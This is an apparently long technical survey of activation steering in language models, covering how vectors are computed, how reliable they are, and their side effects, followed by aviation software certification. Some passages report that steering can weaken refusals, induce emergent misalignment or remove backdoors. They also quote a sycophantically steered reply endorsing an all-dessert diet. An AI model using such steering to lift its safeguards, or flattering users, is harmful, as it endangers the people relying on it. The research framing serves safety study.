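Here $p$ is the question, $c_+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and $c_-$ is the other letter. Both copies share the question, so subtraction isolates the effect of the answer. But if A were always the corrigible answer, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters A and B, so the dataset has to vary which letter goes with the behaviour.

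To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted the vector at each layer of two Llama 2 chat models in turn, and measured the effect on 50 questions they hadn't used to compute the vector. In the model with 7 billion parameters, steering at layer 13 and nearby layers had the largest effect.

During use, the software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

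at every position after the user's prompt. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. One test user proposed eating only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector and a multiplier of 2, the model called this a great idea, and with −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers limited the range. Other researchers also add the vector at the positions of the prompt, which changes what the model takes from the question as well as how it writes the answer.

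### Adding a direction and removing it

Dividing a steering vector by its length gives a direction $r$ of length 1. The component of an activation along this direction is $h\cdot r$, and directional ablation removes it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot r)\,r$$

For $r=(0.6,0.8)$ and $h=(2,1)$, the component of $h$ along $r$ is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$. Adding $3r=(1.8,2.4)$ to $h$ gives $(3.8,3.4)$, whose component is 5. Ablation subtracts $2r=(1.2,1.6)$ from $h$ and gives $(0.8,-0.6)$, whose component is 0. The table also includes an activation whose component starts negative, and an operation that sets the component to a chosen value, here 1.5.

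| Activation | Component | After adding $3r$ | After ablation | After setting the component to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1)$ | 2 | $(3.8,3.4)$, component 5 | $(0.8,-0.6)$, component 0 | $(1.7,0.6)$ |
| $(-1,-0.5)$ | −1 | $(0.8,1.9)$, component 2 | $(-0.4,0.3)$, component 0 | $(0.5,1.5)$ |

Addition shifts both activations equally, so their components still differ by 3. Ablation sets both components to zero, which assumes that zero means the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that activations typically lie far from zero, so an ablated activation may be unlike anything the model normally computes. They instead set the component to its average on texts without the behaviour, as shown in the last column for an average of 1.5. The operator can then add back a measured amount of the behaviour. In one recurrent language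 model, ablation produced gibberish, while their method produced coherent text.

Later layers can also write an ablated component back into the residual stream, so researchers usually ablate at every layer and position. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tried both addition and ablation on an 80-layer Llama 3.3 model. The model had asked a clarifying question instead of answering 42 of 100 requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as a message with an unkind tone. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute a direction at layer 40, from the difference in average activations just before the model responded, and the other half to test it. The table shows how often the model asked a clarifying question at different strengths of the added direction.

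| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. When the two halves of the requests swapped roles, the number fell from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction hardly changed the number. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses something along the computed direction.

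### Other sources of directions

The weights of a trained linear probe also form a direction. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, cites a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones on many topics. But a probe can pick up anything that helps it classify. For example, Park and colleagues explain that a probe for French could learn gender as well as language if the French texts in its training data are mostly about men.

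A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Jalal-Kamali trained one to predict from the Llama model's activations whether the model would ask a clarifying question, and it scored 87% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe on a much smaller model, which had written none of the answers, scored 72%. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and both models represent that. Only an intervention, such as the ablation, can show that the information affects the answer.

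Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set. They find these directions without labelled examples. Researchers then name a direction by looking at the texts in which it is active. They found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

Persona vectors start from a written description of a character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that uses the description to obtain two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Operators can also use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, by measuring the activations' component along it without changing that component.

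Function vectors and task vectors come from prompts that contain examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites. Researchers take activations that seem to summarise the task and insert them while the model processes a prompt without examples. If this works, the model performs the task anyway. ("Task vector" also has another meaning, the difference between two sets of weights.)

### Steering only when a condition holds

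To avoid steering every request, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a switch. Besides the behaviour vector $v$, their method, CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ that represents a kind of prompt, such as requests for legal advice. In its basic form, the switch computes

$$s(h)=\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

and the software adds $\alpha v$ if $s(h)$ exceeds a threshold. With $c=(0.6,0.8)$ and a threshold of 0.5, the activation $(2,1)$ scores 0.89 and triggers steering, while $(2,-1)$ scores 0.18 and doesn't. The formula ignores sign, so $(-2,-1)$ also scores 0.89 even though it points away from $c$.

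An automated search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. Once the condition holds, the software keeps adding the behaviour vector for the rest of the answer. An operator can also combine conditions, for example to make the model refuse if a prompt matches either of two categories. Later methods allow finer control. *GAPS* (2026), for example, selects which individual entries of the activation to change.

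Steering can be limited to prompts that meet a condition, which gives it something like an edit scope. A classifier decides when to turn steering on. If steering stays off throughout a request, the model computes exactly what it would have computed without it. But the classifier can turn steering on for the wrong prompts or miss the right ones, so a claim that it selects the right prompts needs statistical evidence.

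### What the arithmetic guarantees

Adding $\alpha r$ raises the component along $r$ by exactly $\alpha$ at the chosen layer and positions, apart from rounding error, and ablation makes it zero. Both results hold for every input, whereas ROME guarantees an output for a single key. But the steering guarantees concern a number inside the model and don't establish how that number affects the model's answers.

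#### The direction may mean more than its label

Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, simulate this by building each activation from a target feature $v_0$ and other features $v_i$:

$$x = a\,v_0+\sum_i b_i v_i$$

The difference between the averages of two groups of activations is then

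$$\Delta\bar a\,v_0+\sum_i \Delta\bar b_i\,v_i$$

where $\Delta\bar a$ and $\Delta\bar b_i$ are the differences in average strength. The vector points purely along $v_0$ only if the other terms cancel. If the sycophantic answers in a dataset are also more cheerful, the vector will contain cheerfulness. More examples reduce accidental differences of this kind but not systematic ones.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a steering vector. For the same behaviour, the different prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. A label such as "sycophancy" therefore doesn't correspond to a unique direction.

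#### Later layers may restore the behaviour

A model can produce the same behaviour without the ablated component. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, that component was zero at all 80 layers, yet the model still asked clarifying questions in 9 and 5 of the 50 cases. Marshall and colleagues note that ablating the difference between two groups' averages also removes everything a linear probe could use to tell the groups apart. But later layers are nonlinear and may be able to use information that such a probe can't.

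#### Behaviour may not change in proportion to strength

In the same experiment, lowering the strength from 0 to −3 cut clarifying questions by 24 percentage points, while raising it to 3 added only 10. Stronger steering may not even increase the intended effect. Panickssery and colleagues tested their sycophancy vector on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered that probability to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

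Layer normalisation is one reason to expect diminishing returns from stronger steering. It rescales activations before later layers use them, so an activation's direction matters more than its length. In the worked case, the cosine similarity between $h$ and $r$, which is 1 when they point the same way, starts at 0.89. Adding $3r$ raises it to 0.98, and adding another $3r$ raises it only to 0.99. Each addition also makes the rest of the activation, including information from the question, relatively smaller. This probably contributes to the poor text that strong steering produces.

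### How steering differs from a weight edit

Some steering can become a weight edit. Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. For ablation, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives a proof. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, $t$ its input and $x$ the residual stream before it writes. If earlier ablation has left $x$ with no component along $r$, ablating the sum gives

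$$(I-rr^\top)(x+Wt)=x+W't,\qquad W'=W-rr^\top W$$

Replacing every such matrix, including those that produce the starting vectors, therefore has the same effect as ablating at run time. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) applies this kind of weight change to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

Ordinary steering keeps the vector outside the model, so an operator can switch steering off for a single request, whereas undoing an edit means restoring or recalculating the old weights. But the serving software has to apply the steering correctly on every run. Anyone who copies only the weights gets the unsteered model, and a software update that skips the steering step or numbers the layers differently can disable steering without changing the weights. For this reason, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats run-time ablation and the mathematically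 equivalent weight edit as different threat models.

A test of steering therefore covers a particular combination of weights, vector, layer, positions, strength and software. Jalal-Kamali collected the original answers from a commercial hosting service but had to steer a separate copy of the model, and so checked that the two agreed without steering. Their answers fell into the same category for 48 of the 50 test requests. An operator who moves a tested vector to different serving software needs to run at least that check and another with steering on.

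## How reliably does steering work, and what else does it change?

Steering usually moves a model towards the intended behaviour on average, but on many inputs it moves it the other way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues drew attention to this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). According to Braun, they found that some behaviours hardly responded to steering and that vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed.

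### Inputs that move the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how common the problem is. They used 36 sets of two-option questions, each about one behaviour. One set tests whether the model prefers immediate rewards, for example by offering it 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour, they computed a vector by contrastive activation addition from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others, using a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their measure for a question $x$ is

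$$m(x)=\text{logit}(y^+)-\text{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y^-$ is the other answer. This difference is the log odds between the two answers. Steering goes the wrong way on a question if it lowers $m$ when it should raise it.

That happened on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. In Braun's thesis, steering raised the log odds of the intended answer by an average of 2.1 to 3.2 for the six behaviours that responded best, depending on how the training prompts were written. A rise of 2.1 multiplies the odds by about eight. But steering lowered the odds on between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions for these behaviours. For the six behaviours that responded worst, it lowered the odds on about half of the questions, and the average effect was negative with some types of training prompt.

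A vector that pushed each question at random would move about half of them the wrong way. The worst vectors therefore seem to have no consistent effect on the behaviour they target, rather than the opposite effect. The measure also counts every decrease, however small, so it doesn't show that a third of the model's answers changed for the worse.

These figures come from one fairly old model, but the variation isn't limited to it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, cites *Steering off Course* (2025) as further evidence that steering effects differ between prompts, concepts and models. The source of the vector may matter too. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, reports in its subtitle that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, so an operator should compare an autoencoder's direction with a simpler baseline before using it.

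### Predicting which behaviours respond

A steering vector made by averaging the differences between pairs represents those pairs well only if the differences point in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$. Their average, $(0.9,0.3)$, has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If the second difference is $(-0.8,0.6)$ instead, the two largely cancel. Their average, $(0.1,0.3)$, is a third as long as the first average and has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each difference.

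Braun and colleagues found that behaviours whose pairs agreed more in direction showed larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. In Braun's thesis, the differences for individual pairs were about twice as long as the resulting steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Because all vectors had the same multiplier, behaviours with better agreement also received a stronger push, which could explain part of their larger effects. The result for wrong-way questions is better evidence that agreement matters, because lengthening a small push changes the size of its effect but not usually its sign.

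Steering also tends to work when the activations for the two kinds of answer form distinct clusters along the steering vector, and tends not to when the clusters overlap. Braun found other directions that separated the clusters almost completely, even for behaviours that responded badly to steering. This is little evidence that a better steering direction exists, because the test used 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

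More training pairs of the same kind are unlikely to make steering more reliable, because a precisely estimated vector can still describe the behaviour poorly. About 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours. When Braun added instructions to the training prompts, ten pairs often gave nearly the same vector as 500, but those vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether such measurements predict success in newer models. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of each dataset served to build the vector $\mu$ and the other half to test it. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

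$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

which compares the squared distance between the two groups' averages with the total variance inside the groups. They measured steerability as the slope of the average log odds against the steering multiplier. The correlation between the two was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. It stayed at 0.74 when they controlled for the dataset or for the layer.

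The ratio may work because it reflects how closely the computed vector matches the target feature's direction. In their simulated activations, where that direction is known, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the closeness of the match. This supports the idea that steering fails when the vector doesn't match the feature's direction, though the simulation assumes that a single true direction exists.

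An operator can compute these predictors before steering the model and use them to discard poor candidate vectors. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained, and the slope is an average over questions, so a good score doesn't identify the inputs on which a vector will steer the model the wrong way.

The average effect of steering can be very stable across sets of questions. Raj steered seven behaviours in both directions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, chose the layers and strengths on one set of questions, and then tested the 109 distinct settings on new questions. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the first set and 12.4 on the second. The settings also ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.945. This is compatible with Braun's experiments, where steering moved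 many answers the wrong way, because a vector can have the same mixture of good and bad effects in two random samples from the same source.

However, the settings are specific to each model. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

### Does the effect belong to the labelled direction?

A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy might work by making the model keep to the facts, by making it contradict everyone, or by disturbing it in a way that happens to favour the intended answers. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) distinguish these possibilities by comparing the vector with control directions that disturb the model equally.

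They don't match the controls by length, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees. Instead, they measure how far each direction shifts the model's predictions on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour:

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

They adjust the strength of every direction until $\kappa$ is between 0.09 and 0.11, without checking how the direction affects the behaviour. If the vector then outperforms the controls, a larger general disturbance can't be the reason.

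The main experiment used 128 questions about sycophancy and a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. The steering vector raised the log odds of the intended answer by 4.23 on average. For comparison, the experiment included 320 controls of each of three kinds.

| Control | How it is made | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the vector | Controls with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the vector |
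|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any direction in activation space | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | A random mix of the eight directions along which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | The original pairs, each reversed with probability one half | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The vector passed against the first two kinds of control but narrowly failed against the sign-randomised controls. Its corrected p-value there was 0.016, and Luo and colleagues had required less than 0.01. They also tested the questions on which each direction did worst. The seventh-lowest change for the real vector was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved clearly the wrong way, and on this measure the vector did not outperform any of the three kinds of control. They don't know how sensitive this test is, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim rather than as evidence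 against it.

#### When the control resembles the vector

The last column of the table explains much of the failure against sign-randomised controls. Randomly reversing pairs is meant to remove the behaviour while keeping everything else about the data, but this would not work if all the pairs had exactly the same difference $d$. The average would lie along the line through $d$ no matter how many pairs were reversed. After rescaling, about half of the controls would be identical to the real vector and the rest would be its exact opposite, so the vector could never pass.

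Real data come close to this case. All four controls that beat the vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of these similarities depends mainly on how much the individual differences lie along their average. This is nearly the same as the directional agreement that predicts good steering, so this control is less informative for behaviours with more coherent directions. They still report the test as failed because they had fixed it in advance, but conclude that researchers should publish a control's similarity to the vector with its result.

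Raj found the same pattern. The steering vectors outperformed nearly all random directions of the same length in 105 of the 109 settings and nearly all random directions matched by KL divergence in 92, but nearly all sign-randomised controls, which Raj calls label-shuffled, in only 79. These comparisons are rough because each setting had just 20 controls of each kind, but they make it unlikely that disturbing the model alone produced the effects.

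A vector can outperform random directions without being the only one that produces its effect. Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls and compared each direction's effect with its similarity to the real vector. Directions nearly perpendicular to the vector produced about 29% of its effect, and those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 produced 73%. Reversing the vector changed the log odds by −3.90. The effect clearly depends on direction, but many directions that differ considerably from the labelled one would produce most of it.

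#### Vectors that pass, and what passing leaves open

Some steering vectors do pass the test. In a later study with 512 test items and 999 controls of each kind, Luo and colleagues found that vectors steering models to continue English text in French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen3. None of the three passes was robust when the researchers relaxed the assumption that either member of a pair was equally likely to come first, so even the best results depend on how the data were made.

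An operator also can't learn from controls whether the label describes the behaviour correctly. To test this, Luo and colleagues wrote two versions of prompts about 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored two models in two ways. Steering against sycophancy improved all four scores when the user was wrong, so an evaluator who tested only mistaken users would have counted all four as successes. But it lowered three of the four scores when the user was right, as one would expect from a model that simply contradicts people.

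When three people rated the models' written replies, the models ranked differently than they had on scores of fixed answers. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and did not become noticeably worse when the user was right. Qwen3, the only model that had fully succeeded on fixed answers, improved by less than 2 points. Almost all the replies reached the 64-token limit, so the result may not hold for longer answers, but it suggests that scores of fixed answers are a risky substitute for ratings of written replies.

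### How much ability does steering cost?

Raj gives the clearest account of the trade-off between steering a behaviour and preserving a model's abilities. For each model, behaviour and direction, Raj first chooses a layer by its effect on the behaviour, then tries several steering strengths and measures accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text).

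A steering strength is allowed only if the loss of accuracy stays within a fixed limit on all three benchmarks, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. If the limit is 3 percentage points, a strength with an estimated loss of 2 points fails when the interval extends to a loss of 4. The procedure selects the allowed strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or no steering if none is useful. Raj then fixed the setting before testing it on new questions about the behaviour and new benchmark questions.

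| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings with any steering, out of 56 | Settings that passed both new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Under the tightest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still had the intended effect on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. Some of the other 15 may have done no real harm. For example, steering might change whether the model is right on 6% of 1,500 questions, equally often for better and for worse. The true loss would then be zero, but the lower end of the interval for the change in accuracy would be more than one point below zero. Testing on larger benchmarks would show how many of the 15 failed for this reason.

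The 3-point budget limits accuracy loss only on the benchmarks it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen for that budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and average accuracy fell by 10.2 points, more than three times the loss permitted on the protected benchmarks. With only 64 problems, the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a 6.6% increase in perplexity, and stronger steering generally raised perplexity more.

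#### From fixed choices to written answers

The intended effects carried over unevenly to other kinds of test. Vectors meant to increase or reduce hallucination had the intended effect in seven of eight cases on TruthfulQA, which they had not been tuned on. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, or the reverse, 14 of 16 had an effect in the intended direction. Where the original effect was clear, about half of it typically remained.

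Written answers were harder to steer. For three behaviours, a language model scored the replies to 24 prompts from 0 to 4 by how strongly they showed the behaviour. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

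Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. But adding the refusal vector did not increase refusal, and subtracting the hallucination vector seems to have produced slightly more hallucination than no steering. These settings had been chosen for their effect on two-option questions, and success on those questions did not reliably predict how steering would change what the model wrote.

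The scores need some caution because Raj did not check the judge against human ratings, and the automatic judge in Luo and colleagues' study agreed too poorly with people to pass its calibration test. Raj also excluded 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one reply in each set did not end within 4,096 tokens. Users would notice this failure, but the averages don't include it.

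Newer methods try to reduce side effects by limiting how far steering can shift the model. Raj cites one that bounds the KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs and another that rotates activations without changing their length. The GAPS paper, whose method steers only selected entries of an activation, reports a better trade-off between changing behaviour and preserving ability. Raj tested only plain contrastive activation addition, so the survival rates in the table may understate what these methods can achieve.

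### Effects on other behaviours

Benchmarks of ability also miss changes in how a model behaves. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured these changes for 67 behaviours, from explaining code to showing empathy, in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. They first checked whether each steering vector reliably changed the behaviour it targeted, and between 47 and 52 of the 67 did, depending on the model.

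They then steered each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours. In 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, one behaviour's vector significantly changed the other behaviour. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

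Many of these effects are unsurprising, because a single pattern, ranging from brief to elaborate replies, accounts for about 64% of the variation. A vector that makes a model more thorough will also make it less concise, and few operators would call that an unintended side effect. But about half of the significant effects remained when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

Two behaviours can also affect each other in opposite ways. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same in both directions. In Ong and colleagues' data, cosine similarity explained at most 23% of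 the variation in side effects. Raj found a similarly weak relationship, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of steering with one on the behaviour targeted by the other.

Ong and colleagues therefore tried to predict side effects from the unsteered model. They trained a linear map $W$ to estimate how activations at the steered layer carry over to a layer four or five steps later, and a linear probe $r_j$ to detect each behaviour $j$ at that later layer. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

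$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

The method needs at most about 2,000 ordinary replies, compared with 128,000 steered ones to measure all the effects directly. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of an effect less accurately than a baseline that used only which behaviours tend to change under any steering.

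Such forecasts could help an operator decide what to test, but they are wrong too often to replace testing. The underlying measurements are also less certain than their statistical significance suggests. A second language model agreed closely with the first one's scores, but human raters reproduced the ordering those scores gave for only four of the fifteen behaviours they checked.

#### Safety

Several studies cited by Ong and colleagues report that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. Ong and colleagues also found that low similarity between a vector and the model's refusal direction does not indicate that the vector is safe. The *SteeringSafety* benchmark (2025) covers nine aspects of safety other than refusal.

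Fine-tuning a model on unsafe examples from one narrow task can make it behave unsafely in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering can also cause it. The researchers computed vectors from the difference between a model fine-tuned in this way, mainly on insecure code, and the original. Adding such a vector to the original 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, whereas the unsteered model almost never gave harmful answers. The effect also appeared in other models, but its severity varied widely.

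Both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they measure lost refusals more directly than bad behaviour in ordinary conversations. Because the vectors came from models trained on unsafe data, the experiment does not measure how often well-meant steering goes wrong. The experiment's result matters most to an operator who obtains a vector from someone else. A vector derived only from programming tasks changed the model's answers about fraud and disinformation, so testing it only on programming would have missed its worst effects.

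### The strongest claim available

Raj's study comes closest to what an operator would need, because it fixes each setting before the final test and measures benefit and damage together. For a particular model, vector, layer and strength, it can show with 95% confidence that steering raises the average probability of the intended answer on new two-option questions from the same source and, also with 95% confidence, that accuracy on three named benchmarks falls by no more than 3 percentage points. Of the 55 settings Raj tested this way, 40 passed. Even for those 40, the results don't cover written answers or abilities outside the three benchmarks, and steering could still lower the probability of the intended answer on a substantial minority of questions.

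## What do certification rules in critical sectors demand?

Raj's best steering settings support a statistical claim about average behaviour on named tests. A certifier, by contrast, first asks how much harm a failure could do. In aviation, industrial plant and cars, the answer sets an assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Aviation has the most detailed rules and the most detailed proposals for neural networks.

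### How severity sets the assurance level

Before designing an aircraft system, engineers list the ways each of its functions could fail and classify the effects. For large aeroplanes, American and European guidance sets a maximum probability for each class of failure. DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, assigns a level to each class and a number of objectives to each level.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
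|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possible injuries | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly higher workload | $10^{-3}$ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E | 0 |

The required assurance level depends on how the software is used. If a program suggests a cruising altitude and the pilot decides whether to follow it, a bad suggestion is a minor failure. The same program would need a higher level if the autopilot followed its suggestions without the pilot's approval.

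Designers can also lower the level of individual parts through the system's architecture. If two independent computers would both have to fail before the aircraft was lost, the system standard ARP4754B allows the manufacturer to develop each at level B instead of level A.

### Why aviation software has no failure rate

The probabilities in the table apply to a failure of the whole function, whatever its cause. To calculate them, engineers use the failure rates of hardware, which wears out or breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out; a programming error is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives.

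The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that safety assessments do not quantify the reliability of software. Instead, assessors accept that the risk of a serious error is low enough if the developer has used a recognised assurance method throughout. They deal with the remaining risk through the system's architecture, for example by checking that one error can't disable both a system and its backup.

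Testing couldn't supply the missing number at the higher levels. By the calculation used earlier for the 300 Space Needle questions, showing that a failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour would require about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

DO-178C relies on process and traceability. The developer turns the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and finally into code. Reviewers check each step against the one before. Every requirement must be traceable to code and tests, and all code must be traceable to a requirement. Testing must also cover abnormal conditions. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that engineers examine how the software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

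Changing approved software means repeating part of this work. The developer identifies the requirements, code and tests that the change affects, then updates and re-verifies them. Traceability makes this practical by showing what a change can affect.

### Why structural coverage says little about a neural network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. Suppose a requirement is that the aircraft must sound a warning if it is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code contains one decision with two conditions. Level C requires tests that run every statement, and level B requires tests that take every decision both ways. At level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests here:

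| Below 500 feet | Gear up | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |

The tests come from the requirements, so code that they never run may do something no requirement asks for. If a programmer had added an unrequested rule that silences the warning at high speed, these three tests would never run it. The developer would have to find a missing requirement, write a missing test or remove the code. Coverage is therefore one of the main defences against unintended behaviour.

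A neural network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights and add the results, and any input runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron is active to some degree on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The network may still have learned unintended behaviour, but that behaviour is spread over the weights, so no unused line of code reveals it.

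Traceability fails for a similar reason. An engineer can trace the warning's 500-foot limit to a line of code, but can't trace a requirement to particular weights among millions. Bezzecchi and his colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, note that industry studies from 2020 and 2021 had already concluded the traditional methods were not enough on their own.

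### EASA's learning assurance

EASA calls for learning assurance, a set of planned activities meant to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, work on data it has not seen, and be robust. Issue 02 is guidance that prepares for future rules, but EASA already uses it as a basis for agreeing conditions with individual applicants.

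Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA extends this to a W:

1. The applicant writes requirements for the component that contains the model and defines its operational design domain, for example the range of weather, lighting and camera blur in which it has to work.
2. The applicant collects, labels and checks the data, and divides them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
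3. After training, the applicant verifies the model on the test set. If the results lead to more training, that test set may no longer be valid and the applicant may need a new one.
4. The applicant freezes the model, converts it to run on the aircraft's computer and checks that the conversion hasn't harmed its properties.
5. The applicant tests the model inside the complete component, and then the component inside the aircraft system.

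Traceability is still required, but it applies to the data. The applicant must be able to trace each data set to its source through every processing step and reproduce each step. This can reveal which data produced a faulty model, but it doesn't connect a requirement to the weights that fulfil it.

#### Generalisation bounds

EASA wants applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning a limit on how much worse the model can do in operation than in development. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error rate in operation, the claim has the form

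$$P\big(|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|<\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the claim is wrong. One bound from statistical learning theory is

$$|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With $d=1{,}000$, $N=100{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. With 10 million examples, it could be as large as about 3 points. A family with a VC dimension of a billion would need about 120 trillion independent examples to limit the gap to 1 point.

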